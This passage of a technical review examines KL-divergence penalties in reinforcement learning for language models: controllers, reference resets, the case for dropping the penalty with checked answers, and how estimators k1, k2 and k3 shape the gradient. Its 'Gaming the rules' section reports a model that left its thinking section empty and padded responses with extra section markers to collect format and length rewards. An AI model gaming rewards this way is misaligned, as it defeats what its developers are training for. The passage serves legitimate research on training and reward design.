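Schulman and colleagues had earlier used a similar controller, but theirs limits how much the policy changes in a single update, as PPO's clipping does. It measures the divergence between the policy before and after the update, then halves β if the divergence is below the target by more than a factor of 1.5 and doubles β if it is above the target by more than that factor.

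Small policy updates can add up quickly. In one robot task, the first update moved the policy by about 0.02 nats. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so a hundred such updates would add up to about 2 nats if their directions were unrelated, but about 200 if they all went in the same direction. Language model training looks more like the same-direction case, since Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

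They also noted that PPO's limit on each step makes this divergence grow much more slowly, and that the limit seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did, though they didn't know why.

Some reports that training collapses without a KL penalty concern a penalty that limits how far each update moves the policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a GRPO baseline, trained from scratch, with a penalty of 0.04 towards the policy that generated the current batch. When rewards were sparse and came only at the end, removing this penalty made the error rise during training. The baseline had no pretrained reference, so the result is evidence for limiting each update, not for staying near an earlier model.

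### Moving the reference

Some recent algorithms use the sampling policy as their only reference. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes one, KLPO, for training agents that use tools. These agents' episodes can last minutes, so workers generate text with old copies of the model while the main copy keeps learning. The usual correction for old data multiplies each update by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Over a long response these ratios become extreme, and clipping them biases the update.

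KLPO instead penalises divergence from the sampling policy, μ. The best policy for one such step is given by the formula for π* with μ as the reference, which in logarithms is

β log [π(y) / μ(y)] = f(y) − c

where f is the reward or the advantage and c is the same for all responses to a given prompt. The algorithm treats this as a regression problem and adjusts π by least squares until the two sides match on the sampled data. The ratio appears only inside a logarithm, so it doesn't explode, and there is no separate reference model to store. *Bellman Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from the same kind of step, applied token by token.

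In this scheme, β controls how far the policy moves in each step. The next batch comes from a newer policy, and the penalty is then measured from that policy. Nothing in the objective refers to the initial model.

A reference reset does the same thing at longer intervals. In the two-outcome model, replacing the reference when the log-odds have reached s sets the resistance back to zero and moves the balance point to s + 1/β. Each reset moves the balance point, so the final policy depends on how many rounds the developer runs.

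Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, argue that this makes training more reliable. They worry that a policy can lose its best response while its average reward is still rising. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.12, the second-best has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 0.80, and all others have a reward of 0. The top two are both better than average, so the gradient raises both their scores. But it raises the second-best response's score 2.5 times as fast, because the policy samples that response much more often, and so the best response becomes less likely.

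Huang and colleagues prove that this can get very severe. In their example, the initial model produces the best response at least a sixth of the time, but training makes that response exponentially unlikely, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A penalty towards the initial model doesn't help, because it has to be weak for the policy to get close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty pulls back strongly only after the best response has almost vanished. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round, and the number of steps stays manageable. The example is a worst case, and the proof that resets work assumes a simplified model with fixed features. But the example shows that the penalised objective can have exactly one optimum that training will not reach in any reasonable time.

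Ackermann and colleagues tested resets on summarisation. They compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which in theory have the same optimum after five rounds. At that point, resets gave a similar proxy reward but a significantly higher gold reward. Lowering β on a schedule, to imitate the resets without moving the reference, recovered only part of the gain. With β tuned for each method, resets raised the win rate of a one-billion-parameter model from 62.2% to 78.1%. Resets also did better than every fixed β at the same divergence, so the distance the policy moved doesn't explain the gain either. Ackermann and colleagues attribute it to the path the policy takes. Long rounds let the policy settle where small parameter changes barely affect the reward, and the reward model tends to be more accurate there. But on an instruction-following task, where they stopped every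 run early, resets did slightly worse than a fixed reference at two of the three model sizes.

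## The view that the penalty is unnecessary

The third view is that developers can set β to zero whenever a program checks the answers. This idea spread in the spring of 2025, when research groups were trying to reproduce DeepSeek-R1. A survey of their work, *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists six projects that trained without the penalty and two that kept it. Both approaches produced good results, but the count is weak evidence for or against the penalty because most of the projects also changed several other things.

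### The arguments for dropping it

In RLHF, one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy where the reward model's scores are still valid. This is unnecessary with a rule-based checker. If the right answer is 42, the program checks for 42 whichever policy wrote the response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) concludes that this removes the reason for staying near the reference, and assumes β = 0 throughout.

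Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DAPO* that the penalty is unnecessary when a model is being trained to reason at length. RLHF aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it started, whereas a model that learns long reasoning can end up far away. Early in their training, the model almost never checked or reconsidered its own steps, but later it did. A penalty would count against that new behaviour at every token.

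The penalty also requires memory and computing time. At two bytes per parameter, a frozen copy of a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes, and the training program must run every sampled token through it. In *Magistral* (2025), the company Mistral reports that under GRPO the policy diverges substantially even with the penalty, and that it could not justify the extra computation for the copy.

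A weak penalty still lets the policy move far enough from the reference to learn behaviour that earns reward, which weakens the argument from distance. Suppose the reference answers a question correctly once in a thousand attempts. The nearest policy that is always right is then ln 1000, or 6.9 nats, away. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that distance is 0.007, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Even at 100 nats, the penalty would be only 0.1. The starting model may also be closer to the goal than Yu and colleagues' account suggests. Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, and found that it already wrote things like "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning.

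### Recipes and ablations

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open base model, and tested it on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. The model scored 30% with plain GRPO and 50% with their full method. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model, using twice as many training steps.

The researchers added their changes one at a time. Ignoring responses that ran past the length limit raised the score from 30% to 36%. A looser limit on increases in a token's probability raised it to 38%, a gradual penalty for excessive length to 41%, and equal weight for every token to 42%. Skipping questions that the model always or never got right raised it to 50%. Removing the KL penalty was not one of these steps. The experiment shows that a recipe without the penalty can work very well, but it provides no evidence that the penalty's absence contributed to the 20-point gain.

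One of these changes also stops the policy from becoming near-deterministic, which Ziegler and colleagues had used the penalty to do. Under the usual 20% limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, while a token at 0.9 has no effective limit. Yu and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% after seeing the policy's responses become nearly identical.

Liu, Chen and colleagues reached 43.3% on the same competition with a seven-billion-parameter model, after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. They did not compare this with a penalised run, and other choices, such as the prompt, made a large difference in their tests. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, and 0.0% when the question was in the prompt template DeepSeek had used for R1-Zero.

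Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the penalty in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with ordinary PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. On the seven-billion-parameter model, they compared using a KL term in the loss and in the reward with using neither. The unpenalised run had the best average score on three benchmarks, and its responses lengthened more. In a similar test on a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 model, leaving out the KL loss again gave better results.

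This is the most direct evidence for the third view, but it has gaps. The text does not give the β of the penalised runs, so the penalty may have been too strong. Large batches of 8,192 responses also helped keep training stable, as did taking only one policy step per batch, which meant the policy never learned from stale samples. Hu and colleagues cite the computation the penalty requires as a reason to drop it, but they kept PPO's critic, which took 12 training steps for every policy step.

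*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a seven-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason from R1's outputs, with β = 0.001. The developers then continued training the resulting model in two separate runs, one with the same β and one with β = 0. With the penalty, the divergence from the original model fell rapidly towards zero, and according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* the AIME score levelled off. The developers set β to zero for all their released models.

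That result is hard to explain. In the two-outcome model, a β of 0.001 hardly slows the policy, and in Mistral's account the policy diverges regardless of the penalty. Perhaps much of the divergence was drift that earned no reward. On a token that makes no difference to the answer, positive and negative advantages cancel out over many samples, so even a very weak penalty eventually outweighs them if it always pushes in the same direction. This would explain the fall in divergence, but not why the score stopped rising.

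The reasons given for setting β = 0 also conflict. Mistral dropped the penalty because it did not keep the policy close to the reference model, while Skywork's developers dropped it because it kept the policy too close. Both can be right about their own runs, since the effect depends on β, the learning rate and the length of training. But evidence that the penalty does nothing is not evidence that it does harm, or vice versa. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports a third possibility in training for translation, where removing the penalty made responses longer but quality improved with or without it.

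### Gaming the rules

Hu and colleagues write that a minimal reward leaves no room for reward hacking, but more elaborate rules can be exploited. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded partly for using a format with separate sections for thinking and the answer. The model sometimes left the thinking section empty. When the researchers added a reward for length, it padded its responses with extra section markers. In both cases it exploited the kind of format and length rules that Hu and colleagues deliberately left out, not the check on the answer. The example therefore supports their advice to keep the reward simple, but it also shows that replacing a learned reward model with rules does not by itself prevent reward hacking.

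The same researchers found that training easily collapsed without a KL penalty and that a β of only 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that their particular task may be the reason.

Reliable checking also depends on choosing suitable questions. Hu and colleagues removed multiple-choice questions and proofs from their data because their program could not easily grade them. Yu and colleagues had a language model rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one question had the answer 11 − 2√6, and the new version asked for the sum of the three integers in that expression. The argument that nobody can fool the checker is convincing for questions like these, but it applies much less to essays, advice or large software projects, where a program can check only part of what matters.

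Even a perfect checker does not prevent overfitting. Yu and colleagues found that the final reward on training questions often had little correlation with accuracy on validation questions.

Some researchers would drop the penalty even with a learned reward model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a method that leaves it out and adds a bonus to hedge against errors in the reward model. The method's gold reward peaked at 1.43, against 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO. However, it still measures KL divergence to set the size of the bonus.

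### A weak penalty with resets

NVIDIA's ProRL recipe is the main practical argument for keeping the penalty. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's outputs and trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on some 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following. They used DAPO's looser clipping and question filtering, but added a KL penalty to the loss with β = 0.0001. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they reset the reference model and cleared the optimiser's state, the running averages of past gradients that determine the size of each step.

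The training took eight runs. The first became unstable near the end, and when the researchers extended it without changes, the score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. After a reset with the same settings, scores began improving again. Later runs added new data, a penalty for responses that failed to end properly, more samples per question and a longer context. The final model beat the starting model by about 15 points in mathematics, 14 in programming and 55 on logic puzzles. Part of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model often put its answers in the wrong kind of marker, even on simple arithmetic.

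Liu, Diao and colleagues kept the penalty to preserve variety in the model's outputs, stabilise training, and reduce overfitting to spurious reward signals. In reply to DAPO and similar work, they argue that the case for β = 0 often applies to base models that have not been fine-tuned, whereas their model could already write coherent reasoning. The distinction is sensible, since a fine-tuned model has more ability to lose. But Skywork's model, which started from one trained on R1's outputs, and the fine-tuned Llama model in Hu and colleagues' second test both did better without the penalty.

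It is also hard to tell how much the penalty contributed to ProRL's success. *Scaling Up RL* compares how β = 0 and β = 0.0001 affect entropy. But each reset changed the optimiser as well as the reference, and several runs also changed the data or the reward. At β = 0.0001, when a token's probability has moved by 1 nat, the penalty is about 10,000 times weaker than a typical advantage. During the third run the model began repeating its answers without stopping, and the researchers fixed this by changing the reward.

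The researchers introduced resets because the KL term can come to dominate the loss, but a term can make up much of the loss without having much effect on the policy. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so the rest of the loss stays close to zero even when its gradient is large.

It is unclear which formula ProRL used for the penalty. *Scaling Up RL* gives the same estimator as *DeepSeekMath*, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that ProRL used half the square of the log-ratio.

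### Which models keep the penalty

Published practice with checked answers ranges from no penalty to a weak one.

| Source | Starting model | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B base | None |
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base, 0.5 to 32 billion parameters | None |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | None |
| *Magistral* | Mistral's own models | None |
| *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* | Models distilled from R1 | None, after a test at β = 0.001 |
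| *Scaling Up RL* | 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 | β = 0.0001, with resets |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | DeepSeek-V3-Base | β = 0.001, with a reset every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek's own base model | Strength varies by domain |

The last row comes from *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), whose model is much larger than most of the others. DeepSeek trained it on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single stage, using rules to score reasoning and agent tasks and a generative reward model to score general tasks. The objective keeps the KL term, but DeepSeek found that different domains benefit from different penalty strengths, and that a weak penalty or none at all could work better for mathematics. This is close to what we should expect if the third view is right, because checking is most reliable in mathematics. It also suggests that no single β is correct for a general-purpose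 model.

For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains with GRPO and then merged them into one model by distillation. A developer who works this way can choose a different β for each expert.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these settings for their leading models, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are trained with a penalty. In 2025, Yu and colleagues complained that OpenAI had concealed key training details in its account of o1, an early reasoning model, and that DeepSeek had done the same in its report on R1.

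### Scores outside the target

The projects without a penalty show that scores on the trained task can rise without one, but only some of them checked whether anything else got worse. Hu and colleagues tested their largest model on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where it scored 84.9 and the base model scored 83.3. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version, it scored 74.4 and the base model scored 55.1. So training without a penalty need not damage general knowledge. However, both tests consist of questions with a single right answer, as did the model's training. They would not detect a change in its tone, its honesty or the requests it refuses.

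*APO* (2025) reports a result less favourable to this view, for a model that handles images as well as text. On MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, the run without a penalty was ahead at most steps, but its score later began to fall while the penalised run kept improving. The penalised model also did consistently better on general benchmarks. The researchers attribute these losses to forgetting. A shorter experiment judged only on MathVista would have favoured removing the penalty. As Dymetman notes, the objective at β = 0 makes no reference to the base model, so nothing in it opposes such losses.

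A third option, besides keeping or dropping the penalty, is to change it. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the usual penalty ties the policy to the reference's wrong answers as well as its right ones. It proves that the optimal policy under that penalty always gives wrong answers some probability, though this probability is negligible at a β as small as 0.001. Its more useful contribution is a replacement penalty, CoKL, which compares the two policies only on their correct answers. In the earlier example with two correct answers, A and B, the optimal policy under CoKL always answers correctly and keeps their odds at 4 to 1, whatever the value of β.

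CoKL also addresses the complaint about memory. The developer samples correct answers from the reference before training, and training then needs only those samples, not the frozen copy. But the method protects only the prompts for which the developer has collected such answers, so it does not protect behaviour that no verifier can score.

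## How the penalty is computed, and which gradient results

A training program uses a sample of responses to estimate both the reverse KL in the objective and its gradient, which it needs to update the model. A formula that estimates the divergence well often gives the wrong gradient when differentiated, although many developers have chosen such formulas assuming the gradient would be right. Some common choices penalise a different divergence from the one in the objective, and one applies no penalty.

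### Three formulas for the divergence

For a sampled token, let δ = π_ref/π, the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The log-ratio is then −log δ. The three usual estimators are

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½ (log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

k1 is the log-ratio itself, so its average is the reverse KL, although single values can be negative. k2 is never negative, but its average is not exactly the KL divergence. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1. The addition averages zero, because Σ π × (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1, so k3 also has the right average. It is never negative either, since log δ is never greater than δ − 1.

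In the earlier example, the reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.368 nats.

| Formula | Value when the policy draws A (90%) | Value when it draws B (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

In *Approximating KL Divergence*, Schulman (2020) compared the formulas on pairs of normal distributions with equal widths and slightly different means, using ten million samples. The table gives each formula's bias and the standard deviation of its single-sample estimate, both as multiples of the true divergence.

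| Formula | Bias, true KL 0.005 | Spread, true KL 0.005 | Bias, true KL 0.5 | Spread, true KL 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| k2 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
| k3 | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

When the distributions are very close, k1 is extremely noisy. Measuring a divergence of 0.005 with a standard error of 10% would take 40,000 samples with k1 but only about 200 with k3. Most of k3's advantage disappears at a divergence of 0.5, where the same precision would take 400 samples with k1 and about 290 with k3.

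The bias of k2 grows with the divergence. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that the expected value of k2 is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the true KL. In Schulman's second example, the variance is 1 and the true KL is 0.5, so k2 averages 0.625. Averaging over more samples reduces spread but not bias, so at this divergence k1 is more accurate than k2 with 17 or more samples. Schulman concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better, since it has no bias and the smallest spread.

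### Where k3 breaks down

That conclusion depends on the two distributions overlapping well. k3 becomes unreliable when the policy gives almost no probability to a token that is still likely under the reference. Suppose the reference gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.00001. The policy draws this token once in 100,000 samples on average, and δ is then 10,000. Most batches of 10,000 tokens don't contain it, and their k3 estimate is about 0.1 nats too low. In the few batches where it does appear, it adds about 1 nat to the average. k1 doesn't have this problem because it uses the logarithm of the ratio, and the logarithm of 10,000 is only 9.2.

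In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu and colleagues show that the variance of δ equals the chi-squared divergence, Σ π_ref²/π − 1, which can be very large or infinite even when the KL divergence is small. For two normal distributions, k3 has infinite variance unless the policy's variance is more than half the reference's. They tested a policy with a standard deviation of 0.2 against a reference with a standard deviation of 1, where the true KL divergence is 1.134. In all four runs of 10,000 samples, k1's average was within 0.01 of the true value. k3's average ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, and its measured standard deviation from 1.5 to 26.7. Reinforcement learning also tends to produce a narrow policy relative to a wide reference.

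A language model has a finite vocabulary and normally gives every token some probability, so the variance for a single token is finite, but it can still be far too large to average out in any practical batch. k3 is also biased if the policy gives some tokens zero probability, as it does when the program samples only from the most likely tokens, because δ then averages less than 1. Liu and colleagues give the example of a policy uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and a reference uniform on the interval from 0 to 2. The true divergence is log 2, or 0.69, but k3 averages 0.19.

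Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, found the same problem in text. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model to write positive film reviews, drew 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, and estimated the divergence from the original model. With one sample per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16, and k3 gave 6.28 nats with a standard deviation of 2.54. The large errors came from negative reviews, which the original model often wrote and the tuned model almost never did. Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability, though missing the rarest samples would also lower it.

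Amini and colleagues calculated k3 from the probability of the whole review, whereas GRPO calculates it token by token. Ratios for single tokens are much less extreme, so the result overstates the danger in ordinary training. It still shows that k3 can perform poorly, despite behaving well in Schulman's examples. Even when they chose the best multiple of δ − 1 from a pilot sample, the spread was 0.16, no better than k1's.

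### Using the whole vocabulary

Their own estimator removes part of the noise in a different way. To sample a token, the model has already calculated a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program can therefore work out the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position,

Σ_a π(a | s_t) log [π(a | s_t) / π_ref(a | s_t)]

and add these up along the sampled response. Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellisation, which means replacing a random quantity by its average given what is already known. Here the preceding text s_t is known and the next token is the random part. The result has the right average, is never negative, and never has a larger variance than k1.

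In the film review experiment, this reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11, about as much as doubling the number of samples would. The remaining noise comes from the preceding text, which is still sampled.

Amini and colleagues argue that the extra sum adds little computation compared with calculating the probabilities. But Liu and colleagues write that limited GPU memory makes calculations over the full vocabulary infeasible for large models. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a response of 16,000 tokens involves 2.4 billion probabilities per model, or 4.8 gigabytes at two bytes each. k1 needs only 16,000 probabilities per model. A program can process the response in pieces and discard the probabilities as it goes, so limited memory makes the full calculation inconvenient but not impossible.

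### A good measurement can be a bad loss

Schulman wrote about measuring a divergence, for instance to monitor a training run. *DeepSeekMath* instead put k3 in the loss, where only its gradient affects training.

To see the difference, treat the response as a single choice y, and let k be any formula that averages the right value:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) k(y)

A change in the model's parameters affects this sum in two ways. It changes how often the policy chooses each y, and it changes k(y), because the formula contains π. Since ∇π = π ∇log π, the product rule gives

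∇KL = E[∇k(y)] + E[k(y) ∇log π(y)]

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use this split to explain why common implementations go wrong. When k is in the loss, the software differentiates the formula but not the sampling, so it computes only the first term. When k is in the reward, it acts as a fixed number that multiplies ∇log π, so the software computes only the second term. Since k1 and k3 both average to the true KL, either placement gives the correct gradient only if the term it leaves out is zero.

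All the cases follow from the fact that the average of ∇log π over the policy's own samples is zero. This average is Σ π ∇log π = Σ ∇π, and probabilities always sum to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

**k1.** The reference is frozen, so ∇k1 equals ∇log π, which averages to zero over samples from π. Putting k1 in the loss therefore adds random noise to each update but no penalty, whatever the value of β. The zero average also means that the second term is the whole gradient of the reverse KL, so putting k1 in the reward gives exactly that gradient.

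Differentiating the square in k2 gives log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π, the same quantity, sample by sample, that k1 produces in the reward. Liu and colleagues prove this equivalence and recommend either version. So k2 is the only one of the three that gives the reverse KL gradient when it is in the loss, even though it is also the only biased measurement.

**k3.** The derivative of δ is −δ ∇log π, so ∇k3 = (1 − δ) ∇log π. The 1 averages zero, which leaves

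−E[δ ∇log π] = −Σ π_ref ∇log π = ∇KL(π_ref ‖ π)

This is the gradient of the forward KL, so GRPO in its original form measures the reverse KL but penalises the forward KL. (Tang and Munos call the forward KL "reverse" because it reverses the direction used in the objective.)

Tang and Munos observe that the formula k1 + λ(δ − 1) has the correct average for any λ, because δ − 1 averages zero. Schulman chose λ = 1 so that the result would never be negative, but when the formula is used in the loss, λ also scales the gradient, which is λ times that of the forward KL. Setting λ = 2 would double the penalty, λ = 0 would remove it, and λ = −1 would push the policy away from the reference, although the measured divergence would still be correct on average in every case.

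When k3 is in the reward, the program computes only the second term of the split. The two terms sum to the reverse KL gradient, and the first is the forward KL gradient, so the second is the reverse gradient minus the forward one. Close to the reference, the two divergences are almost equal, and their gradients nearly cancel.

| Formula | In loss | In reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Zero on average | Reverse KL |
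| k2 | Reverse KL | Nearly zero close to the reference |
| k3 | Forward KL | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

When the policy is further from the reference, k3 in the reward can push it even further away. Suppose the reference gives tokens A and B probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The reverse KL then rises by 0.20 per unit of A's log-odds and the forward KL by 0.40. The penalty's expected gradient is the difference, −0.20, so the penalty makes A still more likely. This happens because the penalty is 2.39 when the policy draws B and only 0.14 when it draws A, as the first table shows. Since k3 is never negative, it cannot reward the policy for drawing B, even though B is now less likely than under the reference.

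Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 on a tiny model of binary sequences whose true gradient they could calculate. Only k1 in the reward matched the true gradient on average, and k3 in the reward had the largest bias. In experiments with language models, they found corresponding differences in stability.

### A different optimum

The forward KL is zero only when the policy matches the reference, just like the reverse KL, so without a reward both would lead to the same place. With a reward they don't. Tang and Munos give the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty as

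π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (c − r(y))

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. Here the factor that multiplies each reference probability is a simple fraction, whereas in π* it grows exponentially with the reward. In a simulation with 100 possible choices, they confirmed that k3 in the loss led to this policy and not to π*.

In the earlier example with three answers, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 is wrong 0.04% of the time under the reverse KL and 8.9% of the time under the forward KL. At β = 0.001, it is wrong 1 in 10^433 times under the reverse KL and 0.09% of the time under the forward KL. The probabilities of the two correct answers stay in a 4 to 1 ratio in every case, because equal rewards still give equal factors.

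This affects the dispute over whether training ever reaches an end point. In the two-outcome model, the reverse KL at GRPO's original β of 0.04 would stop the policy only at roughly 97 nats. With k3 in the loss and the same settings, the reward and the penalty balance when about 1 answer in 100 is wrong. So one of the drift view's best arguments, that the optimum is too far away to reach, applies much more to k1 in the reward than to k3 in the loss. But the policy a GRPO run approaches is not the Bayesian posterior that Korbak and colleagues describe.

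### The pull on a sampled token

In both versions of the penalty, the gradient is ∇log π times a coefficient. The coefficient is log(π/π_ref) for k1 in the reward and 1 − π_ref/π for k3 in the loss. The penalty makes the sampled token less likely when the coefficient is positive and more likely when it is negative.

| π | π_ref | k1 in reward | k3 in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
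| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.25 | −3.2 | −24 |

The coefficients agree when π is close to π_ref, because 1 − δ is the first-order approximation to −log δ, but they differ elsewhere. k3's coefficient never exceeds 1, however far the policy raises a token's probability. When the policy lowers a token's probability, k3's coefficient grows in proportion to δ, while k1's grows only logarithmically.

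Liu and colleagues conclude that k3 restrains a policy too weakly once it has become confident in a token. This is true of most individual samples but can be false on average. Suppose the policy gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the reference gives them 0.001 and 0.999. On average, the reverse KL pulls the log-odds back toward the reference with a strength of 0.11 and the forward KL with 0.99, nearly nine times as much.

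About 99% of that forward pull comes from the 1% of samples in which the policy draws the neglected token and the coefficient is −99. A group of 16 samples has an 85% chance of not containing the token. The penalty is therefore small in most updates and large in a few, and the common precaution of capping the size of each update removes part of the large corrections. So a developer who compares the two versions at the same β is comparing different penalty strengths as well as different divergences.

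### What a token-level loss leaves out

A response is a sequence of choices, and each one affects which contexts come later. The chain rule writes the divergence as a sum over tokens, so it seems natural to give every token its own loss and add up the gradients. But this leaves something out. By Tang and Munos's derivation, the full gradient is

E[ Σ_t ∇log π(y_t | s_t) × (log-ratio of token t + log-ratios of all later tokens) ]

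The log-ratios of earlier tokens drop out because token t cannot affect them. A token-level loss keeps only the log-ratio of token t and omits the later ones, so it does not account for how token t affects them.

Suppose the reference chooses A or B with equal probability as the first token, and the policy chooses A with probability 0.9. After an A, the policy matches the reference. After a B, it writes 1,000 more tokens that each diverge from the reference by 0.01 nats, or 10 nats in all. The total divergence is 0.37 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.37 nats. For the first token, a token-level loss counts only the 0.37 nats, so minimizing it pushes the probability of A back towards 0.5. If the policy's behavior on later tokens stayed the same, reaching 0.5 would increase the total divergence to 5 nats. Following the full gradient instead raises the probability of A, because avoiding B avoids the 10 nats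 that follow. The gradient term that the token-level loss omits is about 4.5 times as large here as the one it keeps, and has the opposite sign.

k1 in the reward includes the later log-ratios, provided that the algorithm gives each token credit for everything that comes after it, as policy gradient methods normally do. k2 in the loss, applied token by token, does not. The equivalence that Liu and colleagues prove treats the whole response as one action, so it doesn't carry over to the usual token-level implementation.

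With k3 in the loss, the token-level version adds up forward divergences between next-token distributions in contexts that the policy reaches. Its gradient therefore differs from that of the forward KL between responses, which averages over contexts that the reference reaches. If the policy stops using some opening for a proof, k3 still pulls it back towards that opening, but does nothing to preserve what the reference would have written next, because the policy no longer reaches those contexts. Tang and Munos point out that this update does not correspond to any divergence between whole responses. Shah and colleagues warn more generally that using an update that is not the gradient of any objective risks instability, because nothing guarantees that the policy settles near an optimum.

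Including the later terms makes the estimate noisier. If each log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.3 and they vary independently, the sum over 1,000 later tokens has a standard deviation of about 9.5. Tang and Munos suggest two ways to reduce this noise. One is to leave out the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which contribute only noise. The other is to subtract the average total log-ratio of the other responses to the same prompt. Amini and colleagues replace the sampled log-ratios with exact divergences at each position. Their gradient keeps the future term because it has one part for the choice of token at each position and another for the earlier choices that led to that context.

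### Samples from an older policy

Everything so far assumes that the samples come from the current policy. After the first update on a batch, they come from an older one, π_old. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes a second cause of mismatch. The software that generates text quickly is separate from the training software, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token.

The standard remedy is an importance weight, w = π/π_old. Any average over the current policy can be rewritten as an average over the old one:

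Σ π(y) f(y) = Σ π_old(y) × w(y) × f(y)

If an update has raised a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.3, the old samples contain the token too rarely, so each occurrence should count 1.5 times.

GRPO applies this weight to the reward term but not to the KL term, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose recent updates have lowered a token's probability from 0.05 to 0.01, and the reference gives it 0.25. k3's coefficient is then −24. The token makes up 5% of the old samples but would make up only 1% of new ones, so the penalty's push to raise its probability is five times too strong. The error is largest for tokens whose probability the reward has just lowered.

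Zhang and colleagues propose multiplying k3 by the weight, and DeepSeek uses the same correction in V3.2:

penalty = w × (δ − 1 − log δ)

This does more than adjust for old samples. The weight contains π, so the software differentiates it too. Since ∇w = w ∇log π, the product rule gives

w × [(δ − 1 − log δ) + (1 − δ)] × ∇log π = w × log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π

The terms in δ cancel exactly, leaving the coefficient of k1 in the reward, multiplied by the importance weight w. The correction therefore changes the penalty from the forward to the reverse KL, even when the samples come from the current policy. In that case w equals 1, but its gradient is not zero and supplies the half of the penalty's gradient that differentiating k3 alone leaves out.

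For the token in the last example, w is 0.2 and the coefficient shrinks from −24 to −0.64. DeepSeek wanted to fix cases like this. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, plain k3 gives a sampled token a disproportionate, unbounded weight when the policy gives it much less probability than the reference does, and the resulting noise builds up over many updates and makes training unstable.

Differentiating a loss works here because the samples come from a frozen policy. The parameters no longer affect the sampling, so the second term of Tang and Munos's split disappears. All the dependence on the parameters is inside the formula, so automatic differentiation accounts for it. Amini and colleagues make the same point about their own estimator. For the same reason, multiplying k1 by the weight w, which Shah and colleagues mention as an alternative, also gives the reverse KL gradient. The coefficient is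 then w × (log-ratio + 1), and the extra 1 adds noise without changing the average. With k3 that noise cancels, so k3 is the better choice in this setting.

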